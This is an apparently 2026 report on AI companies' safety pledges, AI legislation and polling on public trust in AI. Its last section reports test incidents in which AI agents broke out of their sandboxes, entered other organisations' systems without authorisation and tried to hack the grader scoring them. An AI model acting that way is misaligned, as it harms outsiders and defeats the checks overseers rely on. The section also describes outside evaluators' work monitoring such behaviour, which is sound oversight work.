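More recent surveys suggest uncertainty rather than satisfaction with the companies. In March 2026, 40 Ohio legislators answered an anonymous poll. Most used AI in their work, but they were unsure how to regulate it and who should, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Congressional aides had clearer views on who should regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% wanted both federal and state rules. Another 37% wanted federal regulation alone, the approach Trump favours, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*.

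Few congressional staff expected a law soon. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of senior staff thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. In an earlier edition, apparently from the first months of 2024, 13% thought AI regulation was likely that year. Both figures measure what staff expected, so they don't show how many wanted a law.

Experiments come closer to showing what changes a policymaker's mind, but none has used an AI company's safety claim. The one experiment that tested officials' reactions to voluntary action by firms used environmental pledges. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, varying whether the message contained a story, expert information or only the organisation's background. The researchers' LSE article, *In shaping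 AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that arguments about ethical harm engaged legislators as much as arguments about economic competitiveness, regardless of party. Interest in an email doesn't show how a legislator would vote, but the same method would work for testing how the people who write laws respond to a company's safety framework.

### Replacement or first draft?

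Companies and some governments offered promises as an alternative to law. OpenAI did so in its white paper and, less directly, in its letter on SB 1047, and France, Germany and Italy did so in the negotiations over the AI Act. No American lawmaker appears to have accepted the offer. Lofgren and Newsom gave long lists of reasons for stopping SB 1047, but neither included the companies' safeguards. Wiener cited the companies' commitments twice, once to argue that his bill was reasonable and once to argue that promises were not enough.

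There is much better evidence that lawmakers used companies' promises as a draft of the law. Biden turned red-teaming into a reporting duty, and California, New York and the EU all built their rules around the kind of framework that Anthropic first published in 2023. California's legislature said it was building on industry practice. The frameworks probably also sped up these laws, because legislators could point to companies that already complied.

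Basing laws on companies' promises may also have made the laws weaker. The American laws mostly require what leading companies had already agreed to do, and provisions that companies had not volunteered tended to be dropped in negotiation. It is uncertain whether the laws would have been stronger without the frameworks, since California might have passed something as strict as SB 1047 or nothing at all.

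Other causes could explain much of this history without any help from safety claims:

- **Competition with China.** OpenAI raised it against SB 1047, and Lofgren worried about American competitiveness more generally. It is an argument for weak rules even if AI is dangerous, so it can persuade someone who doesn't trust the companies at all.
- **Lobbying.** Companies won changes to SB 1047 and to the EU's draft. They often used several arguments at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of their safety claims.
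- **Party control.** *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a study of state bills, found that they were more likely to pass when the sponsor's party held both the legislature and the governor's office. Democrats held both in California, New York and Illinois. But a Democratic governor also vetoed SB 1047, and Republican states have been busy too. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that became law in 2025, 62% of them in states that Trump had won. He won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62%. Most of the 219 laws were narrow or had little substance.
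- **Constituents' views.** The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, found voters in both parties strongly against overriding state laws in three polls during 2025, which fits the failure of the ban. Yet Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support for SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

The public record also leaves out most of what companies tell lawmakers in private. TIME obtained OpenAI's white paper only because the European Commission has to answer requests for documents. Congress is exempt from the American equivalent, the Freedom of Information Act, so the public may never find out if a company has privately told senators that its safeguards make a law unnecessary.

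## Public trust as AI use spread, 2024 to summer 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from about a third to about half. Worry about AI and distrust of the companies that develop it hardly changed over the same period. Pew Research Center asks about all three. The worry figures below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the rest come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

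| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Use AI chatbots | – | 33% | – | 49% |
| Use ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | – | 59% | – | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | – | 62% | – | 67% |

The two chatbot figures are not strictly comparable, because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one. But the pollster Morning Consult found a very similar rise, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026 (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The change in Pew's wording therefore probably explains little of the rise in its figures.

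Growth in AI use may have stalled since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people in spring and summer 2026, and the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%.

People who use chatbots mostly find them useful. In Pew's 2026 survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the 30% amounts to roughly six in ten users. Disappointment with the products therefore can't explain much of the distrust of the companies.

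The margin of error for the change in confidence in companies is just under 2 points before allowing for weighting, so the survey could have missed a small shift. The 5-point fall in confidence in government is well outside that margin. Pew finished its interviews on 23 February 2026, the day before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so the 59% figure can't reflect any reaction to the withdrawal.

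### What the flat line allows

The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, with a margin of error for the change of √(1.4² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.3 points. Companies published and rewrote their safety frameworks during those three years, and it would be easy to conclude that none of this had any effect on public worry. The figures allow that conclusion, but they also allow a very different one. Suppose that other events would have raised concern by W points, and that reassurance from the companies lowered it by R points. Pew can only observe the difference:

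W − R ≈ 0

Both could be zero, or both could be 8 points, in which case the announcements would have worked very well without any effect showing in the poll.

There are signs that something was pushing concern up. Pew Research Center also reports that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Concern had room to grow, since nearly half of Americans were not mainly concerned. But many of the people who became more pessimistic about jobs may already have been mainly concerned, so their change of view would not have raised the overall share who were.

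If something did hold concern down, it need not have been the companies' announcements. Using chatbots may make people less worried. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with about 35% of those who had. If use caused that whole difference, a 16-point rise in use would lower pessimism by

0.16 × (54 − 35) ≈ 3 points

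In the spring survey the gap was only about 5 points, which would make the effect less than 1 point. Even these estimates are too high, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

Safety announcements would have had to persuade a lot of people to offset a rise of, say, 5 points in the share who are mainly concerned about AI. In a July 2023 Ipsos poll, only 32% of people had heard about the White House meeting at which companies made their first commitments, and few later announcements got as much attention. If the same share heard about the safety announcements, roughly one in six of those people would have had to stop being mainly concerned, which seems unlikely for news about a company document. A small effect is much more plausible than a large one, but Pew's trend can't rule out either.

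Pew's question also gets the same answer from someone slightly more concerned than excited and someone thoroughly alarmed, so its figure may have missed growing concern among people who were already worried. Morning Consult, which offers a wider range of answers, found that the share who said they do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

Individual people also change their answers more than a flat total suggests. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys, answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at only 0.64, probably because some people answered carelessly and others changed their minds in opposite directions. The total barely moved, with 42% expecting a negative impact in spring and 39% in summer. Over the same few months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so opinion on AI can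 shift quickly when the question is about something concrete and local.

### Two measures of trust that rose and then fell

Other pollsters found more movement than Pew did. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports an annual survey with Bentley University, the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%.

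Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks whether it does more harm than good, and about half of Gallup's respondents say it does equal amounts of both. A person who still worries about AI but has started to find it useful could move from "more harm than good" to "equal amounts" in Gallup's survey without changing their answer to Pew. Such shifts could explain why Gallup's figures improved up to 2025, as use grew, but not why they got worse in 2026.

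The two trust questions also cover different organisations. Pew asks about US companies that develop and use AI, while Gallup asks about businesses in general, which could include a respondent's bank or employer. A safety framework from OpenAI has little bearing on whether a bank uses AI fairly, so Pew's question is the better measure of public trust in AI companies' safety claims, even though Pew has asked it only twice in this period.

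Morning Consult asks about ten AI brands by name and subtracts the share of people who distrust each from the share who trust it. The average score rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs blamed on AI, chatbots involved in mental-health and privacy incidents, and the spread of deepfakes. This news could plausibly have caused the fall, but the only evidence is the timing. Timing alone also can't show that the companies' safety work caused the earlier rise.

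Morning Consult found much less trust when it asked about "AI companies" as a group. The share who thought they could be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 points smaller than the share who thought they could not. People apparently judge the industry more harshly than the brands on their phones. On average, 58% had no opinion on a given brand, so the brand scores reflect the views of a minority.

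Changes in trust in particular brands did not consistently follow safety records. Anthropic has the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but its net score rose by only 1.4 points in a year, which could easily be chance. Google's Gemini gained 6 points despite a lower grade. xAI, which failed the index, lost the most (5.5 points), but people's views of its owner, Elon Musk, could also explain the drop.

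Most Americans don't know Anthropic well enough to reward it for having the best safety grade. In March and April 2026, 17% trusted the company, 9% distrusted it and 73% had no opinion. That August, young Americans trusted its CEO, Dario Amodei, no more than his rivals. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, more than three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with about 70% for Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. This result is harder to interpret because most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring. Some respondents had probably formed a view of Amodei over the summer, but others may have been giving their opinion of AI executives in general.

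### How people read the companies' motives

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% of the 1,690 adults surveyed thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives as equal, and 33% were unsure.

Among people who gave an opinion, nearly two-thirds thought the companies were acting mainly in their own interest. The wording may have encouraged this a little, because the critical answer included a specific explanation, that the rules would "favor established players and block competition", which might have persuaded people who had never thought about the issue. The question was also about proposed laws, and people might be more or less cynical about a company's tests of its own model.

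Morning Consult's results are consistent with this. Only 13% of respondents agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harms of their products, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. These figures don't show that almost everyone else thinks the companies are insincere, because even the most popular favourable statement, that AI companies make information easier to access, got only 31%. Among the unfavourable statements, 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns and 31% that they put profit before the public good.

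The AI company Anthropic (2026) has published similar findings about its own industry. It commissioned a survey in which YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over, in November and December 2025, which institutions they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Trusted by |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
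| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, but it had an interest in the rest of the survey, which it published alongside a description of its own proposals for mandatory independent testing. The most popular ways of making sure AI benefits humanity were holding companies legally liable for harm, which 47% of respondents put in their top three, and prioritising safety over growth (44%). Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing development (27%).

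The national estimates are less precise than the very large sample suggests. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, so the national margin of error is 0.6 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 27,000. A large sample also doesn't correct for any bias in YouGov's online panel. The difference between 15% and 43% is large enough to be fairly reliable despite these limits, but the difference between 19% and 20% is too small to interpret.

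The survey also shows how use relates to trust more clearly than the national trends do. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other people did and were less keen on slowing AI down. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, slightly more than the 71% of the public who did.

### What people say they would trust

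Americans are much more comfortable with outside testing of AI than with companies testing their own systems. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of people in a Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it (respondents could evidently choose more than one). The survey also found that 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to write them together, but only 16% wanted each company to write its own.

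Many people therefore accept a role for industry as long as no company judges itself. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found something similar in a survey of 2,000 American adults for RAND. They asked who should oversee the most powerful AI: the US government, another country's government, a single company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no one. The two partnerships were the most popular choices, which surprised the researchers because the same people had rated American dominance in AI as very important.

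In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight to see whether support for it depended on how the questions were asked.

| Question | For more oversight | For less, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
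| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won in every version, which is good evidence that its popularity doesn't depend on one favorable phrase. But the questions describe different policies, so comparing them only partly tests the wording. National-security testing may have come last because people like that policy less, not because of how the institute described it. The institute also wrote every version. In the most lopsided one, the standards would stop people using AI to make bioweapons, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

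Another pair of questions in the same survey shows more clearly how much answers depend on the alternative offered. When the choice was between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the institute kept the ban's wording the same but added safety rules to the other option, support for the ban fell to 38%. The 19-point drop represents people who would accept a data centre if safety rules were in place. Journalists could accurately cite this poll for a headline that most voters want to ban data centres, or for one that most don't.

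People's support for oversight also weakens when oversight conflicts with something else they want. The newsletter fathomai, in *AI Governance*, describes a survey that made people choose between goals. In that survey, 53% preferred shared decision-making and 35% preferred leaving decisions to companies, but only 49% chose international coordination on the most advanced AI over full American control, which 41% chose. Yet in Gallup's survey, 80% wanted to keep safety and security rules even if that slowed AI development, and 9% preferred speed. People seem more willing to accept slower progress than a loss of national control.

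All of these answers show what people say they want, but not whether getting it would raise their trust. Someone who favours testing by independent experts may never hear that a test took place, or may not believe that experts paid by the company are independent. Companies have used outside testers since at least 2023, and Pew found no more confidence in the companies in 2026 than in 2024. This doesn't prove that outside testing fails to reassure people, because few of them know about it and the tests have been limited.

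Verasight's June survey included one randomized experiment, on a different subject. Verasight described a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told half of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 64% with Sanders' name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But among Republicans, support was 48% with the name and 59% without it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). A pollster could use the same method to measure how much support a safety rule loses when people learn that an AI company proposed it.

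### Differences by age

Pew's national figure stayed flat, but concern rose sharply among young adults and fell among people in their fifties and early sixties. The table shows these changes alongside two results from Verasight.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2023 (Pew) | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| More concerned than excited, 2026 (Pew) | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
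| Companies' proposed rules mainly benefit the companies (Verasight) | 53% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Very concerned that humans could lose control of AI (Verasight) | 34% | 43% | 52% | 56% |

Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. Young people are also more likely than older people to use chatbots, and their use has grown along with their distrust.

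Among those who gave an opinion, 71% of adults under 30 thought the companies' proposals were mainly self-serving, compared with 62% to 64% in the older groups. The age gap is wider among all respondents because older people were more often unsure.

Young adults distrust the companies more but worry less about catastrophe, which may explain why polls disagree about which generation is more worried. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about the risks, concern rose with age, from 41% among those aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those over 65. When Annenberg asked about AI's overall impact on the country, the young were more negative, by 47% to 30%. People may think of weapons and loss of control when asked about risks, and of jobs and social life when asked about overall impact. The samples also differ, since the institute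 used volunteers from online panels and Annenberg recruited at random.

Safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes, so they address the fears of older Americans better than those of younger ones. Testing for biological weapons, for example, does nothing about a student's fear of not finding work. The frameworks probably don't explain the 12-point fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64, because people over 65 are at least as worried about losing control of AI, and their general concern hardly changed.

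### Differences by party

Pew's overall figures on confidence also combine opposite changes in the two parties. These are the shares of each party with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
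| In the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, which probably explains the changes in confidence in government. Confidence in companies also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, though by less. People's views of the AI industry probably follow, in part, their views of the government it deals with. Safety announcements are a less likely cause, because they would have had to reassure Republicans while alarming Democrats.

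Republicans also trust the industry more than Democrats do in other surveys, but the surveys differ on whose trust has fallen recently. In Morning Consult's data, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. In Gallup's data, Republicans' trust fell from 41% to 35% in the past year, the largest drop of any political group. Part of the difference may be that Gallup asks about businesses in general rather than AI brands.

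The parties are much closer on what the rules should be. Verasight found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans wanted companies to publish safety test results, and 91% and 87% wanted independent review. The survey offered no neutral answer, which probably inflated all four figures but would not explain why the parties are so close. The gap was much wider in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those answers partly reflect opinions of the Trump administration, so they are a poor guide to how far the parties disagree about AI itself.

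Verasight also asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the government more to decide if a new Anthropic model was safe. The two were in dispute over one such model at the time. Of those asked, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough to say. Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also leaned towards the government, despite their low confidence in its ability to regulate AI.

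### Where trust is rising

Trust in AI is growing in much of the world. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in more countries than any other AI brand. ChatGPT's net trust score, the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't, was lowest in English-speaking countries and parts of northern Europe.

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Change, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
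| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | +11.0 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

In Japan, the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each rose by 15.5 percentage points over the year, and trust rose too. Trust can therefore rise as AI use spreads, although it has not in the United States.

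However, worry about AI can rise along with trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 30 countries. The share of people who thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. India had the largest increase in nervousness of any country, 14 points, yet Indians' trust in ChatGPT was among the highest in the world and still rising a year later.

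Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last with 31%, far below the average of 54% and Singapore's 81%. Pew asked Americans a similar question the same spring and found that 44% trusted the government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, so the level depends heavily on the wording. Comparisons between countries are also risky because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people, who are often more enthusiastic about AI, and because people in some cultures are more likely to agree with any statement in a survey. These problems affect a country's measured level of trust more than its change over a year, if the pollster uses the same methods each time.

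Trust rose in Brazil and fell in Australia between 2025 and 2026, although the leading companies publish the same safety frameworks and test results worldwide. If those documents strongly affected trust by themselves, trust should have moved in roughly the same direction everywhere. Local news, politics and experience of the products must account for much of the difference. The same announcement might still reassure people in one country and irritate them in another, or get front-page coverage in one and none in the other. None of these surveys asked people whether they had heard of the announcements.

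## Incidents, warnings and the call for a slowdown, April to December 2026

In most of their announcements before 2026, AI companies told the public that somebody was handling the risks. Between April and December 2026, the heads of several companies began to say that the technology was becoming dangerous faster than they could make it safe, and that they needed help from governments and each other.

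The change was clearest at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown by September. In January he had published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which described serious dangers but warned against "doomerism", his word for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In it he complained that sensationalists had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on.

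### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software.

The announcement warned people that an AI model could be a serious hacking tool and reassured them that its maker was keeping it away from criminals. Holding back a product costs a company more than signing a pledge, because it gives up sales, and anyone can see that the model isn't on offer. But a product described as too powerful to sell also attracts a lot of free publicity, and the sacrifice was fairly short. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

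In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic's warning was at least partly accurate, whatever its motive.

In June the companies began asking for help more openly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and promised to help build the systems a credible pause would need. A day earlier, OpenAI had said that no lab should decide the pace of AI alone and that democratic governments had to set the rules.

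Amodei went further a few days later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that regulators should test AI models as they test cars, aircraft and drugs. If models failed, "their release should be blocked or reversed". Two years earlier, Anthropic had told California's legislators that the state shouldn't dictate what a company's safety plan contains.

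### Agents that got out of their tests

That summer, several companies disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet during a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents.

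The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. As Amodei later described it, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

Testing was central to the companies' safety claims. Since 2023 they had told the public that they looked for dangerous abilities before release. These incidents were awkward for them because the testing itself exposed outsiders to the danger.

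OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. But the following month the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns long before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed those concerns (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The public learned about this from journalists, as it had with the computing power that OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023.

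In early September, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) credits his resignation with bringing the safety debate to wide public attention and describes a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

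The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as though this one had happened to it.

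He also explained why he hadn't supported the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The question then, he wrote, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling a dangerous one. In 2026 he thought there was plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

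His plan had three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get continuing, "employee-like" access to check that a company keeps its safety promises, and to report incidents | Each company; Anthropic committed to this at once |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
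| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's | Governments |

Companies cannot easily take the second step by themselves, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On the third, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

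The step Anthropic took alone does not slow AI development, but it lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping its promises, which would matter a great deal if companies later agreed to limits. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean stopping model training, so the essay is closer than it looks to Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause. In both cases the company argued that it couldn't usefully hold back while its competitors pressed ahead, but in September it also asked for someone to restrain all AI companies.

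### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, which makes it harder for the company to blame either for a delay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres.

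Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites posts by all five men as calls to bring outside evaluators into the companies. Bringing in evaluators was the easiest part of the plan to support because it was the least burdensome and did not require anyone to delay a model release.

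Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law requiring tests of the most advanced models, with the power to block unsafe ones. She also called for a ban on selling the best chips to adversaries such as China.

### What employee-like access was supposed to mean

Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

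Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary outside testing falls short. Until recently, testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. The problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. Some of the worst risks also arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every running copy of the model, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning a chatbot.

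But access alone guarantees little. A 2026 Brookings article is titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators lack resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter set some minimum conditions. Evaluators should control what they write and be able to disclose how much access they had. They should not belong to the company, do other significant business with it, or receive any payment that depends on their findings.

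### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

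Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this standard. Accenture is a more doubtful choice because it announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, and the forum's letter advises against evaluators with other significant business ties to the company.

OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

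| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Known size or length | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo for four months; a six-week pilot with Transluce |
| Scope | Employee-like access for METR | A defined set of questions for each organisation |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

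The assignments at OpenAI are useful. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice such attempts. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for successful results). Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

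The rules about talking to employees are the weakest part. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the engineer is not on a list of approved contacts, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Even then, Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent evidence or gets a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI against published mistakes and gossip, but they also make it hard for an employee to raise a concern with the assessors without the company knowing.

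Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

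Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. He pointed out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a later and weaker agreement with the White House, without mentioning what Altman had promised on 12 September. His conclusion seems fair, because evaluators who could speak only to approved employees and couldn't read the company's messages did not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. Still, OpenAI has let Apollo tell the public about these restrictions, which is why outsiders can judge whether the pledge was met.

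Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators will publish uncomfortable findings. On 5 November METR released an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research. NPR reports that METR found a significant acceleration, and that this raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement. The finding matches what Amodei had written about the industry in September. It also suggests that the call for a slowdown had not yet slowed Anthropic.

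### What Americans told Quinnipiac

Eighteen days after Amodei's essay, Quinnipiac University published a national poll of American adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
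| Importance of the country setting guardrails for AI | Very 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not at all 4% |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| The greater worry | People using AI to do harm 52%, autonomous AI agents 33% |

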